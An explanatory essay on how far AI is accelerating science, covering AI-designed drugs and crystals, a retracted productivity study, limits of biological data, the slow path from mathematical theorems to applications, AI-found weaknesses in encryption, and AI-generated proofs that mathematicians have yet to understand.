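At the Pujiang forum, Zheng Shuangjia of Shanghai Jiao Tong University predicted a wave of approvals for AI-designed drugs between 2030 and 2035, Ji Jingjie (季敬杰) reports. If development follows rentosertib's timetable, a drug approved in 2035 would come from a project that began around 2024, and a drug started now would reach patients in about 2037.

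### Predicted crystals and a withdrawn paper

AI made even more predictions in materials science. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make. Kohli writes that they include more than 500 candidate lithium-ion conductors, which battery chemists want, and estimates that all the structures together represent 800 years of scientific progress.

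It is odd to measure a list of predicted crystals in years of progress, because chemists still have to make and test the promising ones, as Kohli says. DeepMind reported at the time that other laboratories had already made 736 of the crystals independently. That is good evidence that the predictions of stability are sound, but little evidence that the materials are useful. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

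The A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Berkeley, was meant to make crystals that had so far only been predicted. In 2023 its team reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days of running without a human operator. The following year a group that included Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. They argued that in about two-thirds of the cases the robot had probably made a known material in which the atoms are mixed at random, and the software had misidentified it as the ordered compound the laboratory was trying to make. The robot could do the chemistry, but the automatic check of the results was wrong. Such a mistake is hard to make in Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. A robot laboratory's usefulness therefore depends on how reliably it identifies what it has made, as well as on how many cycles it can run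 per year.

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a study of 1,018 scientists at a large company that seemed to settle the matter. The company had supposedly given its research teams an AI tool for finding materials in random order, which is nearly an ideal experiment. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

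Journalists and economists cited the paper widely, including in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which now opens with an editor's note. On May 16, 2025, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the paper should be withdrawn.

Many people believed the study because its design was better than anything else available, and its numbers were large but not absurd and fitted what readers already expected. Nobody outside had seen the data. Nobody outside has seen the company logs on how scientists use chatbots either. There is no reason to suspect the logs, but they shouldn't count for as much as the AlphaFold studies, which anyone can repeat from a public archive.

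Even real gains in discovery would be slow to reach industry. Qian Chen of the Suzhou Laboratory told the Pujiang forum that a material often takes decades to go from design to industrial production. Graphene is more than 20 years old and still faces many barriers to mature use. Qian would see it as AI's real breakthrough in materials if it cut that time to three to five years, but not if it only predicted a new superconductor.

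### An AI that proposes the experiments

AlphaFold and GNoME each do one step of the research cycle. In 2026 *Nature* published papers on two systems that try to cover more of it: Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Robin is the better test of AI-directed laboratory work. It searched the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, suggested a way to treat the disease, and ranked drugs to try. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results and proposed what to do next. It identified ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, as a candidate treatment.

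Laboratory results did feed into Robin's next proposal. But the evidence is from cells in dishes, and turning a candidate into a treatment would still take trials like rentosertib's. A reader commenting on Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, which discusses the paper, adds that Robin had specified a particular kind of human eye cell and a natural material for the cells to swallow, but the laboratory used a standard cell line and beads because they were quicker to get. The reader also notes that there was no comparison to show that Robin's ranking was any good. As an inexpensive fix, the reader suggests testing two or three low-ranked drugs alongside the top ones, over several screens, to see whether the top ones work more often. Without that test, the results don't rule out that a skilled biologist picking ten plausible drugs would have done as well.

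Blekhman, who argues against the hype about AI, estimates that reading and coming up with hypotheses may take about 5% of the time in a typical biomedical project, and that the rest is spent waiting. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Ethics review, journal review, contracts between universities, and breeding mice with the right genes each add months.

Biology doesn't account for all of the waiting, and Blekhman's own best example supports the optimists here. A San Francisco start-up called Capable announced that it could go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system was AI that designs drugs. The company had also built its own mouse facility, got its experimental protocols approved in advance, and kept vets on standby. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim, and a day isn't long enough to learn much about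 a chronic disease. But the example shows that a good part of the waiting is administrative and that a determined organisation can remove it.

James Zou of Stanford, who has built virtual laboratories of AI agents, told Hall that laboratory automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work involving animals is harder to automate.

### What the data leave out

Ying Kejun, the Stanford researcher who told the Pujiang forum that natural scientists depend on what they can measure, gave AlphaFold as an example. It worked because the coordinates of a protein's atoms describe its shape almost completely. Most biological data give a far less complete description of the thing being studied.

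The most popular kind of data at the moment comes from single-cell sequencing. Researchers break open a cell and count how many RNA copies of each gene it contains, which gives them about 20,000 numbers, one per gene, for one moment in the cell's life. Ying compared training a model on these counts to training a language model on how often each letter appears in a book, without the text. "Listen" and "silent" have identical letter counts, so a model given only the counts can't tell them apart, however large or well designed it is.

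Biologists have such counts for tens of millions of cells, so the shortage isn't one of quantity. Ying also said that data are plentiful for single molecules and whole populations but sparse in between, where a change in a molecule becomes a change in a tissue or organ. Most diseases occur at this middle level.

Unlike a slow experiment, which a good enough thinker can sometimes shorten or do without, a lack of measurements leaves the thinker able only to guess or suggest what to measure. Zhao Yajie of the Changping Laboratory complained at the same forum that many "discoveries" from AI in biology strike biologists as common sense, which is roughly what one would expect from a strong model working on weak data. Zhao's test for whether AI has arrived in the life sciences is a tenfold fall in cancer deaths.

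This limit could change. Structural biologists also lacked coordinates until they learned to use X-rays on crystals. If someone invents a way to film the inside of living cells, cheaply and for thousands of cells, cell biology might see an advance comparable to AlphaFold. That advance would come mainly from better instruments, with skill at proofs playing only a small part.

### Individual output and the progress of a field

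Even if AI makes individual scientists more productive, their field won't necessarily move faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that the field may even slow down.

The two computer scientists start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by most measures progress has been steady or has slowed. One explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers. When thousands more appear each year, readers fall back on the famous ones, and authors avoid unusual ideas because those would go unnoticed. AI that makes papers easier to write would add to the number published, which the computer scientists compare to widening a motorway when the hold-up is at a toll booth.

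They also expect more errors. They say that even before chatbots, mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and that none of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI led to a tool doctors could use.

The measures of progress are the weakest part of this case, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly admit. One measure rates a paper as "disruptive" if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, and by that standard AlphaFold wasn't disruptive. The argument from errors depends heavily on how a field checks its results, so it is strong for statistical studies of messy data but weak for a proof checked in Lean.

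There is better evidence on whether AI makes scientists choose safer projects. In January 2026, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans published an analysis of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI shrank the range of topics studied by about 5%. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about half of the scientists said AI nudged them towards safer projects, although most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas.

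The first pair of numbers is probably misleading, because ambitious, well-funded people take up new tools sooner. Protein research shows how much this can matter. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, by seongokryu, summarises a study in which AlphaFold users deposited 45 to 49% more structures than similar scientists who didn't use it. If AlphaFold had caused all of that difference, the total number of structures deposited should have risen noticeably as the tool spread, but Hill and Stein found it nearly flat. They also cite work showing that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold in the first place.

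Researchers still disagree about whether AlphaFold narrowed or widened structural biology. Mohnen and Gans studied 530,495 proteins and compared those that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly. For a protein with full, confident predictions, new experimental structures went up by 41%, and follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive went up by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't increase, and the newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of ones already solved. Experimenters were producing more structures of familiar proteins in new conformations or bound to other molecules, and fewer completely new folds.

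Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, studied the same archive and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The share of projects on new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold's release the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change came from papers that cite AlphaFold and from proteins that it predicts with confidence.

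They explain this with a simple ratio. Let z be how far a target lies from what scientists already know, and let

*r(z) = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without it*

Scientists crowd around familiar targets if AI helps most with those, and move to less familiar ones if it helps most where people knew least. Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold helps most where people knew least, because it does well even on proteins with no known relatives, for which scientists previously had nothing to work from.

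The two results conflict less than they seem to. A decline can stop without an increase following, so Sun and colleagues' 4.4 points are compatible with Mohnen and Gans's finding that first structures didn't rise. The groups also define new and familiar proteins differently. They do disagree about direction, but both use public data, so someone can probably settle that within a year or two.

The answer matters for AI too, as Mohnen and Gans point out. The next AlphaFold will learn from the structures experimenters deposit now. A laboratory gets a paper from its tenth structure of a well-known protein, but it gets no reward for how much the structure of an unfamiliar protein would help a future model. If AI makes well-known proteins even more attractive to study, the archive will keep growing but will still contain almost no structures of the kinds of protein that models have the least data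 on.

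## How new mathematics reaches the sciences

AlphaFold, rentosertib and the predicted crystals did not depend on any theorem proved by AI, so there is no laboratory evidence yet that AI's theorems will speed up other sciences. People who expect this rely mostly on historical cases in which mathematics that looked useless at first later became essential.

### From result to use

In 1854, Bernhard Riemann gave a lecture in Göttingen on curved spaces. He started with a rule for the distance ds between two neighbouring points. On flat paper the rule is Pythagoras's theorem, *ds² = dx² + dy²*. On a globe of radius R it is *ds² = R²(dθ² + cos²θ dφ²)*, where θ is latitude and φ is longitude, so a degree of longitude covers less ground near the poles. Riemann showed how to calculate the curvature of a space from such a rule alone, without looking at the space from outside.

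By 1912 Albert Einstein suspected that gravity is a curving of space and time, but he didn't know the mathematics to describe it. He asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, who soon found it in the work of Riemann and his successors. Einstein published the final equations of general relativity in November 1915, 61 years after Riemann's 1854 lecture. For nearly all of that time, no physicist needed the geometry. The last three years went largely into physics, because Einstein wrote down almost the right equations in 1912 and then rejected them for mistaken physical reasons.

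The theorem behind medical scanners had even less to do with the delay. When an X-ray beam enters the body with intensity I₀ and leaves with intensity I, the loss gives the total absorption along its path:

*−ln(I/I₀) = ∫ μ ds*

Here μ is how strongly the tissue at each point absorbs X-rays. A single beam gives only the sum of μ along its path. In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon proved that the sums along all lines through a region determine the value at every point, and gave a formula for it. The physicist Allan Cormack needed this result, worked it out independently, published it in 1963 and 1964, and heard of Radon's work only years later. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, built the first scanner using a third method, and doctors scanned their first patient in October 1971. In one of his early tests, collecting the data took nine days and the calculation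 took two and a half hours on a large computer, so a scanner would not have been practical in the 1920s even if its designers had known Radon's result.

The physicist Eugene Wigner remarks in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960) that in many cases, perhaps most, physicists developed the concepts they needed on their own and then discovered that mathematicians already had them.

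Number theory took longest to find a practical use. Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key. In the RSA system, the receiver picks two primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with a second number, here 3. To send the message 4, someone calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and recovers the message as the remainder, 4. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily find the secret number 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Factoring 33 is easy, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each.

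The RSA encryption method works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763. In 1940 the British mathematician G. H. Hardy still cited number theory as a subject with no use in war. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA in 1977, within about a year of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publishing the idea of a public key. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had found an equivalent scheme in 1973, reportedly in one evening, after colleagues described the problem to him.

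| Result | Use | Years between | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann's geometry, 1854 | General relativity, 1915 | 61 | A theory of gravity that needed it |
| Radon's theorem, 1917 | First scan of a patient, 1971 | 54 | Computers and detectors |
| Euler's theorem, 1763 | RSA, 1977 | 214 | Computer networks and the idea of a public key |

These examples are popular because the delays were so long and the uses so impressive, which makes them a poor sample. A theorem can be put to use much faster when the machines it needs already exist. In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and separately David Donoho, published theorems on reconstructing an image from far fewer measurements than engineers had thought necessary. Fewer measurements meant shorter MRI scans, which hospitals valued highly. In 2017, 11 years later, American regulators cleared MRI scanners that use the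 idea.

The famous cases also leave out every theorem that nobody has ever used, and no one keeps a list of those. The cases therefore show that surprising uses happen, but not how often.

### Counting the steps to a patent

In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones tried to measure the connection between research and patents across all of science. They used citations to link 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research articles. Clancy explains their measure of distance in *How useful is science*. A patent that cites a research article is at distance 1. A patent that cites no article, but cites a patent at distance 1, is at distance 2, and so on. Similarly, an article that a patent cites is at distance 1, and the articles it cites are at distance 2 unless a patent cites them directly.

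Of the articles cited at least once, 80% linked forward to a patent through citations, and 61% of patents linked back to an article. Most of the linked articles and patents were two to four citations from the other group. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents, while materials science, nanotechnology and computer science were among the nearest.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because short chains connect many items in a network of that size and authors cite articles out of courtesy as well as need. The measure also misses some influence, probably most of all in mathematics. An engineer who uses Euler's theorem finds it in a textbook or software and has no reason to cite Euler, and Cormack couldn't cite a paper he had never heard of. The ranking of fields is therefore more reliable than the exact distances.

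The ranking suggests that mathematics mostly reaches inventions through other sciences. Clancy also describes later work by Watzinger and Schnitzer, who found that patents closer to science tend to be worth more, but the science closest to those patents is seldom mathematics. Each step from a theorem to an invention needs someone in another field to find the result, see a use for it and apply it, and proving more theorems doesn't make those people work faster.

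AI might also speed up the sciences by finding existing mathematics that scientists need, as Grossmann did for Einstein. Models can already find a known result stated in another field's terms. This help would draw mostly on mathematics people had before 2026.

### Physics and biology

Wigner distinguished two uses of mathematics in physics. It lets physicists calculate what follows from laws they already have, and it supplies the concepts in which they write the laws themselves, as Riemann's geometry did for gravity. He thought the second use was "something bordering on the mysterious", because laws written this way turn out far more accurate than the observations behind them. Newton could check his law of gravity only to about 4%, but it proved accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a percent. In the 1920s Max Born noticed that Werner Heisenberg's rules for calculating with atoms matched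 the rules for multiplying matrices. Heisenberg had based his rules on motions that repeat regularly. The two electrons in a helium atom don't move that way, yet the matrix theory gave helium's lowest energy correctly to one part in ten million.

Wigner was more careful about the limits of mathematics in physics than people who quote his title tend to be. He argues that physics is possible only because some events depend on very few circumstances. A heavy rock takes the same time to fall in rain or sunshine, whoever drops it, and Galileo had the skill to choose heavy rocks, for which the air hardly matters. The laws of physics also leave out initial conditions, or how things happen to be arranged at the start. Newton's laws predict where a planet will go but don't explain why it started where it did.

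Wigner thought biology might one day have a theory as coherent as those of physics, and that Mendel's laws and the study of genes were perhaps its beginning. Many people think biology has since gained much less from mathematics than physics has. The mathematician Israel Gelfand, who spent years working with biologists, reportedly joked that the only thing more unreasonable than the effectiveness of mathematics in physics was its ineffectiveness in biology.

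Mathematics has been useful in biology. In 1908 the mathematician G. H. Hardy showed how the proportions of gene variants in a population stay constant. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with differential equations in 1952, and clinical trials depend on statistics. But Hardy used school algebra, and Hodgkin and Huxley used a kind of equation that was more than two centuries old, so biologists did not have to wait for mathematicians to prove anything new.

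Wigner's example of the falling rock suggests why. Biology has few cases in which nearly everything is irrelevant, because what a cell does can depend on its strain, its age, the temperature, the supplier of the growth medium and a billion years of evolutionary accidents. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 essay by the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira that borrowed Wigner's title, argued that some subjects resist neat formulas and that simple models with a great deal of data do better there. AlphaFold fits that description fairly well, since it relied on the protein archive and nobody had to prove a theorem about folding first.

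### What the results of 2026 offer

After OpenAI released its 372 families of results in October, people asked what the results were good for. Aaronson (2026) replied in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them.

The release includes a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Phones, scanners and radio telescopes use the transform constantly. The standard method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements, and nobody had beaten that since the 1960s. The new method takes *n* (log *n*)^*a* steps, with *a* just below 1. But *a* is so close to 1 that with a billion measurements the method would save less than a billionth of the work, even if its steps were as simple as the old ones. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon, but other people can now try to lower *a*.

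Many of the other results concern what can't be done, and proving one can be a great achievement without changing anyone's plans if experts already assumed it was true. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also in the October release, implies that for a family of optimisation problems no fast method can get noticeably closer to the best answer than existing ones do, unless P equals NP. In November a start-up called Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture rules out one class of speed-ups from quantum computers. A computer scientist with a large following announced that the proof ended hopes of quantum supremacy, the point at which quantum machines outdo ordinary ones. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, answers that most experts had never believed in those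 speed-ups, and that the proof has no effect on how anyone builds quantum computers or simulates chemistry with them.

Aaronson does expect practical value eventually. He has "no doubt" that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do new things, some of them useful. He is right to emphasize ideas, because a new technique can often do more than the theorem it was invented for. History supports his claim that some uses will come, but it doesn't show clearly when. The work of understanding the papers, which Tao calls digestion, had hardly started when Aaronson wrote. He allows that people might hand that work to AI as well.

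Aircraft designers and weather forecasters use the Navier–Stokes equations every day. According to Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, a proof that these equations can break down doesn't affect the situations in which people use them.

One reason is that engineers don't solve the equations exactly. They divide the air around a wing into cells, and a computer calculates an average speed and pressure for each cell, moment by moment. Swirls smaller than a cell don't appear. The number of cells needed to capture every swirl grows roughly as Re^(9/4), where Re, the Reynolds number, compares the flow's momentum with its viscosity. At a Reynolds number of 10 million, which is modest for an airliner's wing, that is about 6 million billion cells. Engineers use far fewer and replace the small swirls with an approximate formula, which they adjust until it agrees with wind-tunnel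 measurements. The breakdown in OpenAI's proof happens at ever smaller scales, so it would become smaller than a cell and the simulation wouldn't show it.

The equations would also stop describing real air long before any speed became infinite, because the prize problem assumes a fluid that can't be compressed. That is a good approximation for air only below about a third of the speed of sound. The fluid in the mathematics also has to start from a very carefully arranged motion, which there is no reason to expect over a wing.

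A proof that the motion always stays smooth would have changed just as little, because engineers had for decades been calculating as if that were true. They would benefit far more from a reliable formula for the small swirls that is derived from the equations instead of fitted to measurements, but the 2026 proofs don't provide one.

### When the theorem is the attack

Cryptography is different because a cipher is itself a piece of mathematics. RSA is safe only as long as nobody can factor large products of primes quickly. Anyone who found a practical method could break RSA as soon as the method was programmed, without needing a laboratory, a trial or a factory.

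*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an early case. Researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys, because the attack breaks a weaker version of the scheme within hours. But the AES result is only a speed-up, and experts have to confirm that any formal proof of it states the right theorem.

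The findings of late November and early December were more serious. On November 30 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found a theoretical attack involving lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie some of the newer, quantum-resistant encryption. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems much faster than known methods. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that it doesn't break the American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but expects it to improve. On December 3 NIST, the agency that sets those standards, said it remained confident in them.

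Two days after the lattice announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the advisory, which mentions private reports from AI companies of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). British officials confirmed that the discovery existed and also saw no immediate threat.

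Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on December 5 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the new American standards. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves (a related system) was involved. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, the version common in online finance. Both could be right, since an attack can weaken a system without breaking it. Outsiders can't check the findings, but the companies seem to take them seriously. They had planned to move their systems to the new encryption over several years and now aim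 to finish in the first half of 2027.

Someone can find a weakness in an encryption algorithm in weeks, but replacing the algorithm in banks, phones and power stations takes years. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, sensibly concludes that organisations need to be able to replace any algorithm quickly, even one they trust today.

None of this speeds up a science, but it shows that a new result can matter immediately when what it describes is itself mathematical. Even then, the result has to work at realistic problem sizes, and the method that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not.

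### Short of theorems or short of data

Cryptographers have no proof that factoring large numbers or solving lattice problems is hard. People trust a cipher because attempts to break it have failed, and in 2026 machines began to make many more attempts. Algorithm designers also lack theorems they need, as do engineers who work on turbulence, to some extent. Better mathematics could help all of them directly.

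Wigner noted in 1960 that quantum theory and relativity use different mathematical concepts and that nobody had united them. Fundamental physics still lacks both a theory that unites them and the measurements to test one. AI might find a consistent theory, but physicists would need those measurements to tell whether it describes nature.

Weather forecasters have had their equations for more than a century. They lack computing power and a complete picture of the atmosphere when the forecast starts, which is an example of the initial conditions Wigner described. Cell biology, drug development and most of materials science have a more basic shortage of data, because nobody has yet measured what many of their questions depend on.

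Mathematics can still help those fields by improving their instruments. Radon's problem and the theorems of 2006 both concern how to recover an image from indirect or incomplete measurements. Biologists face the same difficulty when they try to watch the inside of a living cell, because too much light kills the cell. A theorem that let them work with a tenth of the light would help them more than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the MRI case is a guide, such a theorem would take about ten years to reach hospitals and less time to reach microscopes, which don't need regulatory approval.

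## Proofs that no one yet understands

Engineers could use the 2006 theorems to build faster MRI scanners partly because mathematicians explained the theorems in papers and talks that engineers could follow. For many of the proofs AI produced in 2026, no one can yet give such an explanation.

### Tao's five stages

In his essay on mathematics in the age of AI, Tao divides the solving of a problem into five stages:

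1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone checks that it is correct.
3. Someone explains it so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Other mathematicians accept it, by refereeing it, publishing it and using it in their own work.
5. The field works it into its standard theory. Textbook authors state the result in its most natural form, connect it to its neighbours, and replace the first proof with the right one.

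AI has sped up finding and checking proofs. Tao expects models to get better at explaining them too, but says that so far they dwell on trivial steps and rush past the new ones. He also warns that a text can be too polished. Human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn to slow down there. Acceptance depends on other people, so authors can't speed it up with better tools. Working a result into the standard theory is the slowest stage, and Tao considers it the most valuable.

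He concludes that a shortage of proofs is giving way to a glut. Suppose each stage, from finding a proof to explaining it, can handle 100 results a year, and AI raises finding and checking to 1,000. Only 100 a year will still reach the textbooks, because the slowest stage limits the total. The other 900 wait for someone to explain them. After five years 4,500 results are waiting, and if people take them in order, a new one waits 45 years. Laboratory scientists who use AI report a similar backlog of untested hypotheses.

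The extra proofs still help in one way, by letting mathematicians choose which results to explain. If they can explain 100 results a year, they can pick the best 100 of 1,000 instead of explaining whichever 100 they have. Theorems differ enormously in usefulness, so the 100 explained each year could become much more valuable. But someone has to recognise the best results before anyone has explained them.

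According to Tao, the Erdős problems website already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. A substantial number still have no expert volunteer to check them, and some of the people who submitted proofs admit that they aren't qualified to do it. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, imagines research groups that each spend a term or a year on one set of AI-generated ideas (*We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, 2026). OpenAI's October release contained 372 families of results, which would occupy 372 such groups for a term if each took one family. If the company published as much every month, about 1,500 groups would have to work on nothing else to keep up.

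Tao says that many applications of mathematics become feasible only once mathematicians have fully digested the theory behind them. If he is right, most sciences use mathematics only after that has happened, and a tenfold rise in proofs is a poor guide to how much new mathematics they will be able to use. The exceptions are results that a computer can run, such as a faster algorithm or an attack on a cipher, which work whether or not anyone can explain them.

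### What happened to the Riemann proof

The checking took about a day. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran four machine checks of his own, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and replayed everything through Lean's kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects each step. He then did the same with an independently written kernel. By November 21 all four checks had finished without an error.

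A few days later Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long worked with Lean, said: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Lean checks every step but doesn't identify the few that matter. Alpöge had published no readable version of the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said one would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and put the figure at about 60,000.

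Efforts to explain the proof started at once. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof. Its readable edition has about 300,000 lines, down from 17 million, and its compact edition has 76,000. Rubinstein directed three AI models in writing a 265-page guide, which derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. He traces that inequality back to 13 further statements, none of which the guide proves outright. Readers can therefore follow the outline but must rely on Lean for the proof of the main inequality. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the mathematician Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

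McBurnett also describes a rival proof, a 940-page manuscript that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This was refereeing, part of the stage that Tao thinks tools can't speed up on their own, and AI sped it up here.

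So the later stages are progressing too, at least for this theorem. But it was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and hundreds of able people set aside other work to study the proof. Few of the 372 families from October will get that much attention. Shortening a proof also doesn't necessarily explain it, since the reason a theorem is true can be almost as hard to find in 76,000 lines as in 17 million.

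People have understood some other AI results more easily. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that send each point to another by multiplying and adding coordinates. For example, (x, y) → (x + y², y) has the inverse (x − y², y), which is also polynomial. The conjecture held that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if it stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere. In July 2026 a three-dimensional counterexample that fits on a page appeared, found with Anthropic's Fable model. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) recount in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that a brief calculation is enough to check it, but that Tao thought it looked like a "massive miracle" and wrote an explanation, which he called a digestion.

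Erdős problem 1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The conjecture was that if every member of such a set is large, the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members *a* can't go much above 1. After an AI proved this, mathematicians rewrote the proof and extended its method, which is how a result begins to enter the standard theory.

### Abel and Galois

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the stability of black holes, thinks a proof matters less than the ideas it introduces. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) he illustrates this with the quintic equation.

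By the 16th century mathematicians had formulas for equations of degree two, three and four that use only arithmetic and roots. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula works for every equation of degree five, but his proof didn't give a general test for which equations can be solved that way. Évariste Galois found the test around 1830. He considered every way of shuffling an equation's solutions that keeps all the algebraic relations among them true. These shuffles form what mathematicians now call a group. Taking a root breaks the group down in a certain restricted way, and a formula exists exactly when a series of such steps can break it down completely. The 20 shuffles for x⁵ − 2 = 0 form a group that breaks down completely, but the group for x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, which contains all 120 possible shuffles, can't be broken down this way.

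Klainerman writes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Those ideas also proved useful in the sciences. In 1891 researchers used group theory to show that crystals can have exactly 230 kinds of symmetry, and in 1962 physicists used groups to predict the omega-minus particle, which experimenters found two years later. Either result would be hard to reach from Abel's proof.

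Klainerman argues that physicists and engineers use theories, meaning concepts, equations and methods, and rarely need the exact statement of a theorem, let alone its proof. This fits general relativity, where Einstein needed Riemann's way of describing curvature, but it fits cryptography much less well. The example of Abel and Galois also makes Klainerman's case look stronger than it is. Abel's proof was useful in its time because it gave people a reason to stop looking for a formula, and both men built on Lagrange's earlier work on rearranging an equation's solutions.

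He makes a similar complaint about the September result on Navier–Stokes. He thinks the flows in OpenAI's proof are probably so unstable that a slight disturbance would destroy them, though nobody has shown this. He would rather know whether fluids stay smooth from all but an exceptional set of starting conditions, which he calls a first step towards understanding turbulence. Neither people nor AI can yet answer that, he says, and it isn't on any list of prize problems.

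### What counts as progress

Many of the mathematicians in this debate quote William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. Collas (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston opens his 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, by rejecting the question of how mathematicians prove theorems and asking instead how they advance human understanding of mathematics.

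In the 1970s Thurston proved one major theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and warning students off it, because they thought he was leaving little for anyone else to prove. Because of that experience, he put more effort into giving others the background and the ideas when he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, and that field grew.

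Chuma and colleagues report that Tao sees something similar after AI results. The people who prompted the model often can't answer questions about the proof or give a talk on it. Fewer seminars and collaborations follow, few newcomers join, and researchers keep promising directions secret for fear that someone with an AI will get results first. This is one mathematician's impression, and nobody seems to have measured these effects. If it's right, a burst of AI proofs could leave scientists with fewer people to consult about the mathematics they need.

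On September 11, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving them was only ever a means to understanding and a rough measure of it. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, summarises their account of how a solution used to bring new methods, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. Some ideas took decades or centuries to become widely used tools. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop.

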